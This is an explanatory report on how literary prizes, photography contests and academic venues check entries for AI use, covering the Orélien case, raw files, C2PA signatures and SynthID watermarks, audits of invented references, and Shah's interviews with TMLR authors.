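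On 25 September the Académie Goncourt, which awards France's best-known literary prize, removed the novel from its list of 16 contenders. It said the book was in all likelihood very largely the product of AI. AFP's *L'Académie Goncourt retire le roman de Thélyson Orélien* (2026) reported that plagiarism was also a reason. The academy made its decision nearly four weeks before the publisher announced any finding from working files.

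Boréal at first sided with Orélien. In September it announced that it was helping him gather evidence of how he had written the book. On 13 October Orélien published a statement denying that a machine had created any sentence of the novel, but admitted plagiarism in earlier writing. The next day Boréal said it had nothing that established AI use with certainty. It argued that a publisher should stand by its authors and did not have to demand proof from them, in a statement quoted in Le Nouvelliste's *L'éditeur québécois Boréal maintient son soutien à Thélyson Orélien* (2026).

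Orélien had stopped gathering evidence by 17 October, according to *Allégations d'IA* (Glorieux, 2026). Boréal said it respected his decision but would have preferred to give definitive answers. His decision left the publisher without the kind of evidence that cleared Nazir and Kundizeza, but it does not prove that he had used AI. A writer may have kept no drafts, or may be worn out after weeks of public attack.

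Boréal dropped him on 21 October. It said that new evidence pointed to AI use in the writing process, despite his repeated assurances to the contrary, and that it would not reprint the novel or publish any more of his books. Bossa (2026), in *Thélyson Orélien admet avoir utilisé l'IA pour ses recherches*, distinguishes a detailed external analysis, which concluded that AI had helped to write the novel, from traces of AI tags in the file data of some working documents. *Award-Winning AI Literature* attributes the tags to the external review.

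Orélien told the newspaper *Libération* the same day that he had used AI, but only for research. Tags in a working file could fit that account, for example if he had pasted a chatbot's answer about a place or a historical event into his notes. They would be much harder to explain if they came from a file of successive versions of a chapter. Legouge (2026) makes the same distinction in *Cette fois, il ne s'agit plus d'un score*, calling the tags important new evidence that does not yet show what the AI did. Boréal said it still did not know how much AI Orélien had used.

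AI use in the writing process is therefore established, and Orélien has admitted using AI for research. The two sides still disagree about whether AI wrote any of the novel's sentences. The case also shows why file data is better at raising doubts than at removing them. A single tag can contradict a writer who says he never used AI, but a file with no tags doesn't prove he is honest, because a careful cheat's file would have none either.

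### Whether drafts or detectors should decide

Sceptics of the two clearances can reasonably object that drafts do not rule out AI use. A writer could ask a chatbot for an outline, a rough draft and three revisions, and save each in its own file. The files would show a real sequence of drafts and real hours of editing. Interviews make this kind of AI use harder to hide, especially when outsiders can confirm the dates, but no prize can prove that a writer did not use AI.

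Defenders reply that a detector cannot prove authorship either, and that an accuser should have more evidence than a score. O'Sullivan noticed several features in Nazir's story that are common in AI prose, such as aphorisms that sound profound but mean little. He still thought Nazir might have written it, and objected to treating a detector screenshot and a Bluesky post as enough to publicly name someone as a fraud.

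The scan of past Commonwealth winners is relevant to this dispute but doesn't settle it. The prize has had five regional winners a year since 2012, so Pangram would have received about 75 stories, of which it flagged three. If all three flags were wrong, its error rate on this prize's winners would be about 4%, hundreds of times the 1 in 10,000 that the company claims. That difference could be a sign that the detector handles such fiction badly, or a reason to doubt that all three flags were wrong. The foundation examined drafts and spoke to the writers, which Pangram cannot do, but it published too little of what it saw for outsiders to weigh that evidence against the scan.

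Mistaken suspicion harms writers even when a prize corrects it. Dancey-Downs compares an accusation of AI use to a scarlet letter, which writers will find hard to shake off whether or not they used AI. That harm is also a reason for restraint in cases without a finding, such as the allegation of AI use against a story in *Harper's Bazaar UK*. The allegation doesn't show that AI wrote the story or that the people who selected it missed anything.

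Many defenders also say suspicion falls disproportionately on writers from Africa and the Caribbean. Kundizeza called AI biased against "natives who seek to write about their own experiences and cultures". The Radical Books Collective, an international group that runs book clubs and literary events, described the accusations against him, Nazir, Orélien and another writer as part of a pattern of targeting Black authors. Kundizeza and Nazir have since been cleared by their prizes.

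This complaint is about both software and people. Kejera calls detectors unreliable and biased against speakers of "non-standard" English. The best-known evidence for this is the 2023 TOEFL study, which tested older detectors. Later tests of commercial detectors were more reassuring, but they did not use literary fiction in Trinidadian or Zimbabwean English. The evidence therefore doesn't show whether Pangram is biased against such fiction.

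In an article quoted by Global Voices, the critic Lina Abushouk argues that publishers and juries have rewarded features such as dense atmosphere and images of poverty and endurance in postcolonial fiction for so long that a language model can reproduce them convincingly. If she is right, a human writer who has learned what prizes reward may sound like a model that learned from the same books. Her argument is mainly a criticism of literary taste, but it also weakens any accusation of AI use based on style.

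Even an unbiased detector would lead to more false accusations against some writers if journalists and readers scanned their work more often. With a false positive rate of 1%, scanning 100 African and Caribbean stories would produce one false accusation on average, and scanning 10 stories by white British authors would produce 0.1. The known cases cannot show whether this is happening, because every Caine winner is African and any accusation against a winner therefore falls on an African writer. A fair test would compare how often people scan the winners of different prizes and how they react to similar scores.

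In November 2026 Philippe Jaenada won France's Goncourt, from which the academy had removed Orélien's novel. The next day he admitted that he had used AI. The admission led to questions about double standards, according to a headline that accompanied Brittle Paper's *Caine Prize Confirms Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza as 2026 Winner* (2026). Whether the academy treated the two men unequally depends on what each used AI for and how much weight the academy gave to Orélien's plagiarism.

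## Camera files and embedded marks in photography contests

Photographers usually have better evidence of origin than writers, because a camera can save a record of the picture when it is taken. A writer's nearest equivalent is a set of drafts. Contest organisers can ask for the raw file (the unprocessed data from the camera's sensor), check for a digital signature made inside the camera, or test the picture for a hidden watermark left by AI software. In most of the disputed cases of 2025 and 2026, outsiders questioned a picture only after the organisers had named it a winner or finalist.

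### Raw files

A typical camera sensor measures light at millions of points, each behind a red, green or blue filter. A raw file stores these measurements along with settings such as the shutter speed. To make an ordinary picture, software works out the missing colours at each point, adjusts brightness and contrast, and compresses the result, usually as a JPEG. An image generator produces a finished picture without any sensor measurements.

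Organisers can compare the raw file with the entry to see what the photographer changed. If the entry contains a bird that the raw file lacks, someone added it. If the organisers of the 2023 Sony awards had asked for a raw file, they would probably have learned, before choosing Boris Eldagsen's portrait, that it was made with AI.

A genuine raw file is strong evidence that a camera recorded the scene, but the scene itself may be fake. In 2018 the Natural History Museum in London disqualified a winner of its Wildlife Photographer of the Year contest because it believed the anteater in the picture was stuffed. The photographer strongly denies this. He gave the museum raw files that he said he took before and after the winning shot, but none of them showed the anteater.

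A file can also pass as raw when it is not. In 2025, Bird Photographer of the Year required shortlisted entrants to submit a raw file or an "original untouched JPEG", according to PetaPixel's *Bird Photographer of the Year Won't Elaborate on Why It Disqualified Winner* (2025). The organisers checked every awarded picture against these files before announcing the results in September. A picture of swallows flying over marigolds passed the check and won a silver award, but the organisers disqualified it in November.

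The contest's director, Will Nicholls, said that new information after the announcement had prompted an extensive technical review. *Bird Photographer of the Year 2025* (Avery, 2025) reproduces the contest's statement that the photographer could not provide a valid raw file when asked again. Nicholls explained that a person can edit a picture and export it with a raw extension, and the resulting file may behave like an original.

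The organisers gave no reason beyond the lack of a valid raw file. They would not say what was wrong with the picture, citing possible legal consequences. They established a breach of the authenticity rule, but any claim that AI was used is speculation.

Nicholls said the contest removes many entries during judging each year, and took its single public disqualification in over ten years as a sign that it catches most violations. But the public record would look the same if other altered files had passed the same check and nobody had complained.

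Organisers can make faking harder by also asking for the frames taken just before and after the entry. An entrant would then have to fake a series with consistent light, background and animal movements. The swallow photographer's caption described the picture as one of many thousands taken with a remote trigger, so if the caption was accurate, neighbouring frames should have been easy to supply.

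A missing raw file proves little on its own, because many older phones and cheap cameras cannot save one and photographers may delete theirs. The absence matters more when entrants were required to keep their originals. A 2024 contest in Nanfeng, a county in southern China, effectively imposed this rule by requiring complete EXIF data, which includes the date, settings and other details that a camera writes into a picture file.

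In April 2025 the Nanfeng organisers dropped a picture of a mandarin harvest after photographers noticed deformed fingers in it, the Chinese news site The Paper (2026) reported in *AI图片频频拿摄影奖引质疑*. The organisers said they suspected AI, and the entrant could not supply the original material. The organisers cited the rules on camera data and on where entrants had to take their pictures, so they could disqualify the entry without proving that AI had made it. EXIF data is weaker evidence than a raw file because anyone can change it with free software.

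### Signed capture under C2PA

C2PA is a technical standard for recording where a file came from and how people have edited it. The name comes from the industry group behind it, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. In a camera that supports the standard, the process works roughly as follows:

1. The camera takes a picture and calculates a hash, a short code that depends on the image data.
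2. It signs the hash with a secret key and attaches the signature to the file, along with details such as the time and the camera model.
3. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. If someone has changed the image data since, the hash no longer matches.
4. Editing software that supports the standard can add a record of the changes and sign the new version.

This would address the weakness that Nicholls described. A person who exports an edited picture as a raw file cannot add the camera's signature without its secret key. Unlike a raw file, a signature can also be checked without an expert's opinion on whether the data looks genuine.

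A valid signature shows only that the camera recorded the light that reached it. If someone photographs an AI image shown on a good screen, the camera will sign the result. A stolen key or a fault in the camera's software could also produce a valid signature on a false picture. Organisers also have to read the record itself, because AI companies can use the same standard to label their images as AI-made.

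A missing signature currently proves almost nothing, because most cameras in use can't make one and many programs and websites remove it when they save or resize a picture. Camera support is growing, though. PhotoWorkout's *AI Made the Hasselblad Masters 2026 Shortlist* (2026) notes that Canon now signs photographs at capture.

It is unclear whether any major contest requires signed capture. None of the organisers in the cases below has announced such a rule. A requirement would exclude most photographers today, a serious drawback for contests that want to attract the public.

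### SynthID and the Tokina winner

SynthID is Google's watermark for AI-made material. In a picture, it consists of small pixel changes that people cannot see but a matching detector can recognise. Because the mark is in the pixels, it remains when someone removes the file's EXIF data or C2PA record.

A SynthID mark is good evidence that an AI tool processed the picture, but it doesn't show how much of the picture the tool made. *We're bringing SynthID to Reimagine in Magic Editor* (2025) announced that Google would also watermark pictures edited with Reimagine, a feature of its photo editor. A real photograph with one altered area can therefore carry the same kind of mark as a picture made entirely by AI.

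This ambiguity was central to a dispute over a contest run by the lens maker Tokina. Tokina employees had picked the winning photo from the 12 monthly winners of 2025, so it had already won once. In April 2026 a Reddit user accused the company of falling for an AI image. PetaPixel's *Tokina Pulls Photo Contest Winner After Reddit Claims it Was AI-Generated* (2026) reported that the picture had a SynthID mark. Many commenters thought AI had made the whole picture.

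One commenter pointed out that the mark could have come from replacing the clouds, removing an object or enlarging the picture. The photographer had also posted a video that seemed to show the same place at midday, while the winning picture showed it at sunset. PetaPixel therefore thought it plausible that the photographer had replaced the sky in a real photograph.

Tokina disqualified the picture for an unspecified violation of its rules. The watermark is good evidence that AI changed the picture, but the claim that AI generated all of it remains an allegation. Raw files could have helped show whether that claim was true, and the photography site The Phoblographer criticised the judges for not asking for them.

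A picture without a SynthID mark may still contain AI-generated material. Many image generators do not use the watermark, and heavy editing might damage it. If the Tokina photographer had used another company's software to replace the sky, there might have been no mark. A contest that relied on SynthID alone could treat two photographers differently for making the same edit. PhotoWorkout reports that OpenAI now watermarks its images too, which reduces this problem, but people can still run generators on their own computers without adding a mark.

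### An owl and a microscope video

Organisers can sometimes decide a case without finding out whether the entrant used AI. The National Wildlife Federation (NWF), an American conservation charity, gave the $1,000 grand prize in its Garden for Wildlife contest to a picture of a great horned owl under a red and green aurora. Commenters on Instagram called it AI-generated. The NWF at first replied with puns, writing in one that there was "No AI here", but then investigated and disqualified the picture because it was a composite of several images.

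The NWF did not require raw files, because it wanted to keep the contest open to people whose cameras cannot save them. To reach its decision, it examined the entry's file data, contacted the photographer, and compared the entry with other pictures and information the photographer provided, according to PetaPixel's *AI or a Composite?*. The rules banned both composites and AI images, so the photographer would have lost the prize if the NWF had found the entry to be either.

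Some of the critics' evidence fits both explanations. The photographer Liz Tran estimated that the aurora would have needed an exposure of at least ten seconds with an f/2.8 lens. The lens the entrant claimed to have used is an f/4 model, according to PetaPixel. It lets in about half as much light, so the exposure would have needed about 20 seconds. An owl would be unlikely to stay perfectly sharp for that long. This suggests that the picture was not a single exposure, but someone could have combined a real owl with a real sky.

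The owl's feet are better evidence of AI, because all four talons on one foot appeared to point forward, which critics said was anatomically impossible. Combining ordinary photographs would not usually produce such a foot. Still, the NWF found that the picture was a composite, and the use of AI is only alleged.

A dispute over Nikon's Small World in Motion contest was about how much AI may add to a real recording. In September 2026, Nikon gave first prize to a microscope video that supposedly showed cilia, the tiny hairs that line the airways, in a child with a rare lung disease. Specialists soon objected. According to the scientists' *Open letter to Nikon Small World in Motion* (2026), the cilia looked ten times as long as the apparent cell nuclei, whereas real airway cilia are slightly shorter than the nuclei.

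The entrant said he had used AI only to make features of a greyscale recording easier to see, and denied that it had generated the cilia or their movement. Nikon initially agreed that this was permitted enhancement (Khedkar, *Nikon Disqualifies Winning Video Over AI Use After Weeks of Controversy*, 2026). A doctoral student then reported what appeared to be an AI watermark in the source image (TechSpot, *Nikon photography contest winner loses title after scientists spot telltale signs*, 2026). As in the Tokina case, a watermark alone could not show whether AI had enhanced a recording or invented parts of it.

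The original recording would have been much more useful. Pleasantine Mill (2026), one of the letter's organisers, wrote in *Please sign and share* that Nikon's rules allowed it to request the original, but that three weeks after the complaints began nobody had released it for outside examination. On 9 October Nikon Small World announced that the video had broken its rules on generative AI, and gave first prize to another entry. It said the decision was not a judgement of the entrant's intent, and did not say which parts of the video AI had made.

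### Who raised the alarm

The Swedish camera maker Hasselblad had the chance to act before the main jury of its Hasselblad Masters contest saw the disputed picture. In April 2026 the company announced ten finalists in each of seven categories, chosen by an internal vote. Reddit and Instagram users questioned one of the street photographs within hours. PetaPixel's *Hasselblad Masters Photo Contest Accused of Shortlisting an AI Image* (2026) reported that the Reddit discussion soon had more than 160 comments.

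Hasselblad investigated and, by 18 May, had replaced the finalist with the entry that came eleventh in the internal vote. The Grand Jury of photographers was not at fault, because it had not yet judged any entries. Hasselblad published no official explanation, according to PetaPixel's *AI-Generated 'Photo' Disqualified From Hasselblad Masters 2026* (2026), but it told the site it would revoke the entry's place only if it confirmed a violation.

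In a Shanghai contest, by contrast, five professional judges gave first prize to an AI image. Members of the public noticed flaws in it, and the organisers promoted the runner-up. The evidence is thin. It comes from *AI-Generated Photo Wins Photography Contest, Deceives Judges in China* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents. AI wrote the entry's summary, which doesn't name the contest or explain what files the judges had.

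In a later, better-documented Chinese case, a picture of three laughing street cleaners won first prize in a city contest in Hohhot, Inner Mongolia, although two of their vests had garbled writing on them. The organisers confirmed in July 2026 that the picture was AI-generated, according to Global Times' *First-prize winner in city photography contest disqualified* (2026). The contest's rules neither banned AI nor required entrants to label it, and nobody had checked the camera data, as *Xinmin Evening News* (2026) pointed out in *AI生图拿下摄影一等奖*.

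| Contest | Who objected | Stage | Files requested beforehand | Organiser's finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanfeng, 2024 | Photographers | After provisional results | Complete EXIF data | Suspected AI, no original material |
| Bird Photographer of the Year, 2025 | Not disclosed | After the awards | Raw file or untouched JPEG | No valid raw file |
| Shanghai, reported in January 2026 | Members of the public | After first prize | Unclear | AI image |
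| Tokina, 2025 contest | Reddit users | After the overall prize | No raw file, according to a critic | Unspecified rule violation |
| Hasselblad Masters, 2026 | Reddit and Instagram users | After the shortlist, before the Grand Jury | Unclear | Violation, no details published |
| NWF owl | Instagram users | After the grand prize | No raw file | Composite |
| Hohhot, found in July 2026 | Internet users | After first prize | No check of camera data | AI-generated |
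| Nikon Small World in Motion, 2026 | Scientists | After first prize | Original video if Nikon asked | Broke generative-AI rules |

Outsiders have an advantage over judges because there are more of them. If each viewer had a 1 in 1,000 chance of noticing and reporting a fault, five viewers would have about a 0.5% chance of catching it, and 5,000 would have about a 99% chance. Each judge should do better than a random viewer, but a large audience also includes people who know what an owl's foot or an airway cell looks like.

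The table exaggerates how often outsiders make the discovery, because organisers seldom publicise entries they remove during judging. It also includes only complaints that led to a disqualification. A large audience is also more likely to accuse honest photographers. Creative Bloq described a 2023 contest whose judges apologised for disqualifying a real photograph they had suspected of being AI-made. Miles Astray's flamingo photograph, which won a prize in an AI category, shows how easily people can mistake a real photograph for an AI image. Raw files can protect honest photographers if organisers ask for them before reaching a decision.

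Faults are also easier to find after someone has pointed them out. Digital Camera World's *How on earth did this obvious AI image get past the judges* called the Hohhot picture clearly AI-made, but the article was written when the result was already known, and the judges had no such warning.

### Changes to the rules

Most organisers promised improvements without specifying new checks. Tokina said it would add "additional checkpoints" before its final decisions, and the NWF promised changes to its procedures without describing them. Nikon said it needed to revisit its rules and how it evaluates entries. Bird Photographer of the Year said it was still refining its verification tools. Hasselblad said it remained committed to authentic photography but announced no new rule.

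The Hohhot organisers suspended their contest, admitted lax vetting and promised stricter reviews. *Xinmin Evening News* criticised them, noting that their 2026 call for entries still had no adequate rules on AI and that they had simply deleted the call after the scandal. In Saitama, Japan, a photography salon withdrew a grand prize from an AI picture of a dragonfly on a frog's head, chosen from 743 entries. The entrant had not generated the picture, according to Unseen Japan's *Photo Contest in Japan Rescinds Award for Stolen AI-Generated Pic*. An online search for copies of the picture might have revealed this without any camera files.

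Contests also need to decide which uses of AI to exclude. *Is Banning AI in Photo Contests Consistent?* (Greis, 2026) argues that many ban AI without distinguishing between software that reduces graininess and software that fills part of a picture with invented content. *An AI-altered photo of a ram won a Maryland State Fair contest* (Bensimon, 2026) reports that the fair introduced rules on generative AI in 2026 after the picture won a category that allowed entrants to embellish their photographs. Because the category invited alterations, a raw file could have shown what the entrant had changed but not whether the change was allowed.

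The scientists who wrote to Nikon proposed distinguishing between "transforming what was recorded and generating what was not". Under this test, false colour would be acceptable but an invented cell would not. Organisers can apply the test by checking the entry against the original file for things the camera never recorded. Small details are harder to classify, since AI software that sharpens a blurred feather may add detail that wasn't in the original.

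Original files are less conclusive in art photography, where heavy editing is normal. Song Qiao, vice-chair of the photographers' association in China's Jiangsu province, told Ziniu News (2026), in *摄影比赛一等奖作品被质疑AI*, that documentary contests can check entries against the original files and shooting data, but art contests have rarely asked for them. Song said most Chinese contests have recently changed their rules. Some ban wholly AI-made pictures and require entrants who used AI for part of a picture to keep its watermark or describe in writing what the AI did. If an entrant chooses the written description, judges again depend on the entrant's honesty unless they also ask for the original file.

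## Checking references, results and authors' knowledge of their papers

In 2023 and 2024, readers found obvious traces of AI in several published papers. In August 2023 the physics journal *Physica Scripta* published a paper containing the words "Regenerate response", the label of a button in ChatGPT. The authors admitted using the chatbot to help draft the paper, and the publisher retracted it. In February 2024 *Frontiers in Cell and Developmental Biology* published a paper with a drawing of a rat with impossibly large genitals and nonsensical labels, then retracted it within days. This was not an undetected AI submission, because the authors had credited the image generator Midjourney. One reviewer had objected to the figures, but the journal published them without a response from the authors. In March 2024, readers noticed that a paper in *Surfaces and Interfaces* began with "Certainly,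 here is a possible introduction for your topic".

Authors can delete a stray chatbot phrase in seconds. References to nonexistent papers are harder to notice, but software can search for them, and several conferences now reject submissions that contain them.

### What an invented reference proves

Software checks a reference list by separating each entry into its title, authors and other details, then looking for the title in databases of published work. If it finds nothing similar, it may search the web before flagging the entry for a person to examine.

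That last step is essential because a missing match doesn't prove a reference is invented. The software may misread an entry, or the databases may not cover the source. A small error rate also adds up over a long list. If software wrongly flagged 1% of real references, a paper with 40 real references would have a 33% chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.99⁴⁰).

A reference confirmed to be invented is strong evidence that nobody checked the final list, since looking up a title usually takes less than a minute, but it is weaker evidence that AI wrote the paper. The computer scientist Jessica Hullman gives an example in *Machine learning research is not serious research* (2026). A friend gave a language model a correct list of references and asked it only to fix the formatting. The model added a nonexistent paper and listed the friend as one of its authors, which could have happened even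 if the friend had written every sentence of the manuscript without AI.

People can invent references too, though it is unclear how often. *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* suggests that this is quite rare and mentions no known cases. But *From existence checking to semantic auditing* says that paper mills, businesses that sell fake research, produced texts with wholly fabricated references long before language models.

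A list of real references doesn't show that a person wrote the paper, either. A commenter on Hullman's post described having a model download each source and quote from it, then having a second model check the quotation. An author who does this can submit an entirely AI-written paper with real references. Those references may still not support the claims they are cited for, but that is much harder for software to check than whether a title exists.

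### References in accepted conference papers

GPTZero, a Canadian company that sells AI detection software, scanned 4,841 papers accepted for the 2025 NeurIPS conference. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers* (Shmatko, Adam and colleagues) lists 100 faulty references in 51 or 53 papers (the company gives both numbers). At least three reviewers had read each paper, and the organisers had told reviewers to flag invented references.

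Some reference entries should have alarmed anyone who looked at them. One listed its authors as "Firstname Lastname and Others", and another as John Smith and Jane Doe. One paper had at least 13 faulty references. Other entries were less serious, such as one that cited a real paper but left out two of its authors, added another and named the wrong conference. That entry would probably not meet Hullman's definition of an invented reference, which is one that an average reader could not trace to a real paper in a reasonable time.

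GPTZero has a commercial interest in the result. The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* points out that the company was promoting its new reference checker. *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* (Goldman, 2026) reports that ICLR hired the company to check future papers after an earlier scan of ICLR submissions. But outsiders can check its findings by looking up the listed references, which they cannot do with a detector score. According to GPTZero, Kyunghyun Cho, an author of one affected paper, thanked the company publicly and said that he and a co-author had checked the references and posted an explanation.

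The company's chief executive told Goldman that around half of the affected papers were probably AI-generated or involved a lot of AI. This estimate comes from a detector, not from NeurIPS, and remains an allegation. If it is roughly right, people mostly wrote about half of the NeurIPS papers with invented references.

The scan also cannot show what share of invented references reviewers missed, because it did not include rejected papers. About 1% of the accepted papers had at least one. The rate was higher at some language processing conferences. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found invented references in 20 papers (0.28%) from the ACL family of conferences in 2024 and 275 (2.59%) in 2025. At EMNLP, one of the largest of these conferences, the 2025 rate was 3.7%. Invented references often appeared among real ones, and reviewers would struggle to recognise them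 outside their own specialism.

### Two audits of the wider literature

In 2026 two research teams measured the problem on a much larger scale. For *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) extracted 111 million references from about 2.5 million papers on the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, where researchers post work before peer review, and in PubMed Central (PMC), an archive of biomedical articles.

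The team first looked for each title in two large databases, which matched 95.1% of the references. They then used a language model to help remove non-academic sources and correct misread titles, and searched for the remaining 1.54% on Google Scholar. The share that still had no match was fairly stable until late 2022. The researchers treated that level as ordinary error and attributed only the increase above it to AI. Their method therefore estimates how many references AI invented without identifying which ones.

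By August 2025 the increase had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PMC. These came to about 12,700 invented references that month. The widely reported figure of 146,932 for 2025 is based on the assumption that the trend continued from September to December. Almost two-thirds of the August total came from PMC, where the team examined a 10% sample of papers and scaled up the result.

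Zhao and colleagues consider their estimate conservative because it counts only invented titles, not real titles with invented details. But it assumes that ordinary errors did not increase. If databases had become slower to add new papers, for example, some of the increase would have nothing to do with AI.

The other audit is the source of the claim that one in 277 biomedical papers had a fabricated reference in early 2026. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published it as *Fabricated citations*, a letter in *The Lancet*, in May 2026. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* reports that they found 4,046 fake references in 2,810 papers, including one paper in which 18 of 30 were fake. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives rates of one paper in 2,828 for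 2023 and one in 458 for 2025. The 2026 rate covers only the first seven weeks of the year.

| | Zhao and colleagues | Topaz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | About 2.5 million from arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PMC | Nearly 2.5 million from PMC |
| Period | January 2020 to August 2025 for arXiv | January 2023 to 18 February 2026 |
| References | 111 million | 97.1 million |
| What they counted | Increase in unmatched titles since 2022 | Individual references judged to be fake |
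| Main result | 146,932 invented references estimated for 2025 | 4,046 fake references found in 2,810 papers |

The two audits' estimates for biomedical papers differ considerably. Topaz's team found about 57 fake references per 10,000 papers in early 2026, or about 0.015% of references, given roughly 39 checked references per paper. Zhao's estimate for PMC a few months earlier is 18 times as high. Topaz's team checked only references with a DOI or PubMed number, according to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), so it would have missed any invented reference without one. This may explain part of the difference. One in 277 is probably too low, but the true rate is uncertain.

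On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to 10% of references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by only 0.1 points. This suggests that many authors accepted a few references from a model without checking them. Neither audit indicates that the problem is confined to a few worthless papers. Papers with invented references tended to come from small teams whose senior author had published little before 2023.

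Zhao and colleagues also measured how well existing checks worked. The volunteer moderators who screen arXiv papers with the help of software rejected a disproportionate share of those with invented references, but an estimated 78.8% of such references still got through. The team then traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions, and estimated that 85.3% of the invented references had survived peer review and editing. This second estimate is uncertain because some unmatched references are real works that the databases lack, and journals were right to keep those. Only the most prestigious tenth of journals had a markedly lower rate, and across the broad middle the rate showed no clear relation to prestige.

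### Penalties for careless use of AI

The NeurIPS board did not commit to removing the papers GPTZero had listed. In a statement quoted by Goldman, it said their content was "not necessarily invalidated", since an author might have asked a model only to format a reference. Hullman replied that references are part of a paper's evidence, so organisers should treat an invented one as seriously as an invented experimental result. She cared less about what happened to the 2025 papers than about whether the board would tolerate such errors in future.

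The board was right that an invented reference does not make a proof or an experiment wrong, but that does not answer Hullman's complaint. Reviewers take much of a paper on trust, and an author who didn't check the references may not have checked the results either. Under the NeurIPS 2026 main track handbook, authors may write with any tool but are responsible for every reference, and including an invented one violates the code of conduct (NeurIPS, 2026).

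In November 2025, ICLR (2025) announced that it would reject papers that contained invented references or whose authors had used AI extensively without disclosing it. Organisers used text detectors only to choose papers for closer inspection, and acted only after a senior committee member had found concrete evidence. The chairs of the NeurIPS 2026 position paper track required less proof, rejecting papers mainly on detector scores.

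ICLR's reference checker made many mistakes. For example, it flagged real papers when authors had translated a foreign title into English. At least three people therefore examined each submission with flagged references, according to ICLR (2026), and authors could appeal against a rejection. Before making final decisions, the conference rejected 779 of 19,525 valid submissions (4%) for breaking its rules, including rules unrelated to references.

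In 2026 ACL imposed the same penalty much later in the process. While preparing accepted papers for publication, its chairs found more than 100 that cited non-existent work. Software had flagged the references and experts had confirmed they were fake. ACL rejected all the papers, whether a person or a model had invented the references, and required any resubmissions to go through the normal process again.

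Losing an accepted paper is a harsh penalty for a formatting accident. The chairs acknowledged that some authors had probably made travel plans. A check at submission would have spared authors the late rejection and saved reviewers time.

arXiv punishes the authors as well as rejecting the paper. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors who submit "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a model's output. He posted the announcement on X, not on a formal arXiv page, as Tay notes. His examples, quoted by 404 Media, included invented references and a leftover comment telling the author that "the data in this table is illustrative". The comment is more worrying than a bad reference, because it suggests that nobody measured the numbers in the table.

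Dietterich said that authors returning from a ban would have to get each paper accepted by a reputable peer-reviewed venue before posting it. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, later told CERN Courier (2026) that only some authors would face this requirement, depending on the reason for the ban, and that it would typically end after three papers. arXiv normally holds all co-authors responsible, except people listed without their permission. If the paper comes from a collaboration of thousands, arXiv would leave the collaboration to find and punish the person who posted it.

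The high threshold protects people against weak accusations of AI use, but it also makes the rule easy to evade. Anyone who removes the chatbot's comments and checks the references will leave no such evidence. Times Higher Education headlined its article *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'*. Zhao's team estimated that arXiv papers from August 2025 contained 3,353 invented references. Even if affected papers had two each on average, arXiv would have had to investigate almost 1,700 papers from that month alone.

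Journal publishers have been slow to correct published papers. When Topaz's team did its audit, publishers had corrected, retracted or otherwise dealt with only about 45 of the affected papers and had taken no action on the other 98.4%. The team recommended that publishers check the references in every new submission and also screen their older articles.

Universities and funders could also treat some invented references as research misconduct, which usually covers fabrication, falsification and plagiarism. *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* argues that an invented citation could qualify when citations serve as data. In a systematic review, for example, the cited studies are the evidence, so inventing one is much like inventing a patient in a trial. An invented citation isn't plagiarism, because it takes nobody's work.

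### The interviews at TMLR

Checking references cannot show whether authors understand their own papers. In August 2026 Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, tried asking authors about their papers. Shah is one of the editors-in-chief of *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a volunteer-run journal. He described the trial in a 16 September post, *Asking Authors About Their Own Papers*, which the Chinese technology outlet Jiqizhixin summarised in *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026).

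During two weeks as the editor on duty, Shah informally picked ten papers that were headed for desk rejection. He sent the authors a short message saying an editor would like to talk to them before review to understand the paper better. One author withdrew the paper, one was too busy to talk, and one made an appointment but did not attend. For the other seven papers, Shah met the authors, who included students, university teachers and independent researchers.

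He asked basic questions about the problem the paper addressed, its notation and its claimed results, then more detailed ones about formulas, theory and the design of experiments. For one paper, the authors answered everything. For three others, they could explain the general idea but had trouble with the technical details. The remaining three papers came from people who had each submitted alone, and none of them could answer even the basic questions. Two seemed to have almost no understanding of their papers, and the third could not find where the paper supported several key results claimed in its abstract.

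Two authors who had failed to answer basic questions later emailed answers, which Pangram classified as 100% AI. Another author, while explaining an analysis, unwittingly described p-hacking, the practice of trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result.

Shah rejected all ten papers. Even the one whose authors had answered every question had a major error in a main conclusion. They acknowledged the error, and Shah allowed them to resubmit the paper after correcting it or narrowing the claim.

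The failed interviews also do not prove that AI wrote the papers. An author might have bought a manuscript from a paper mill, copied a colleague's work or become too nervous to think. AI is a likely explanation when a lone author does not understand their own recent paper, but Shah was testing authors' knowledge and made no finding about where the papers came from. He did not object to AI in itself, and had used a language model to help him understand the papers before the meetings.

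The trial cannot show how common it is for authors not to understand their submissions, because Shah did not choose the papers at random and all ten had already looked bad enough to reject. Even if the seven authors he met had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share unable to answer basic questions would run from about 10% to 82%. The three he did not meet add uncertainty, since some may have stayed away because they could not have answered. The trial was more useful as a test of TMLR's desk rejections, because none of the ten papers deserved review as submitted.

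Interviews also take a lot of time. Shah spent 20 to 25 hours on eight papers, or about 2.5 to 3.1 hours each. *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (Jessica, 2026) reports that TMLR had gone from about 500 submissions every 60 days to 500 every 19 days, which would be roughly 9,600 a year. The table applies Shah's time per paper to this total and to the number of ICLR 2026 submissions.

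| Papers chosen for interview | Number | Hours needed |
|---|---|---|
| All TMLR submissions in a year | 9,600 | 24,000 to 30,000 |
| All valid ICLR 2026 submissions | 19,525 | 49,000 to 61,000 |
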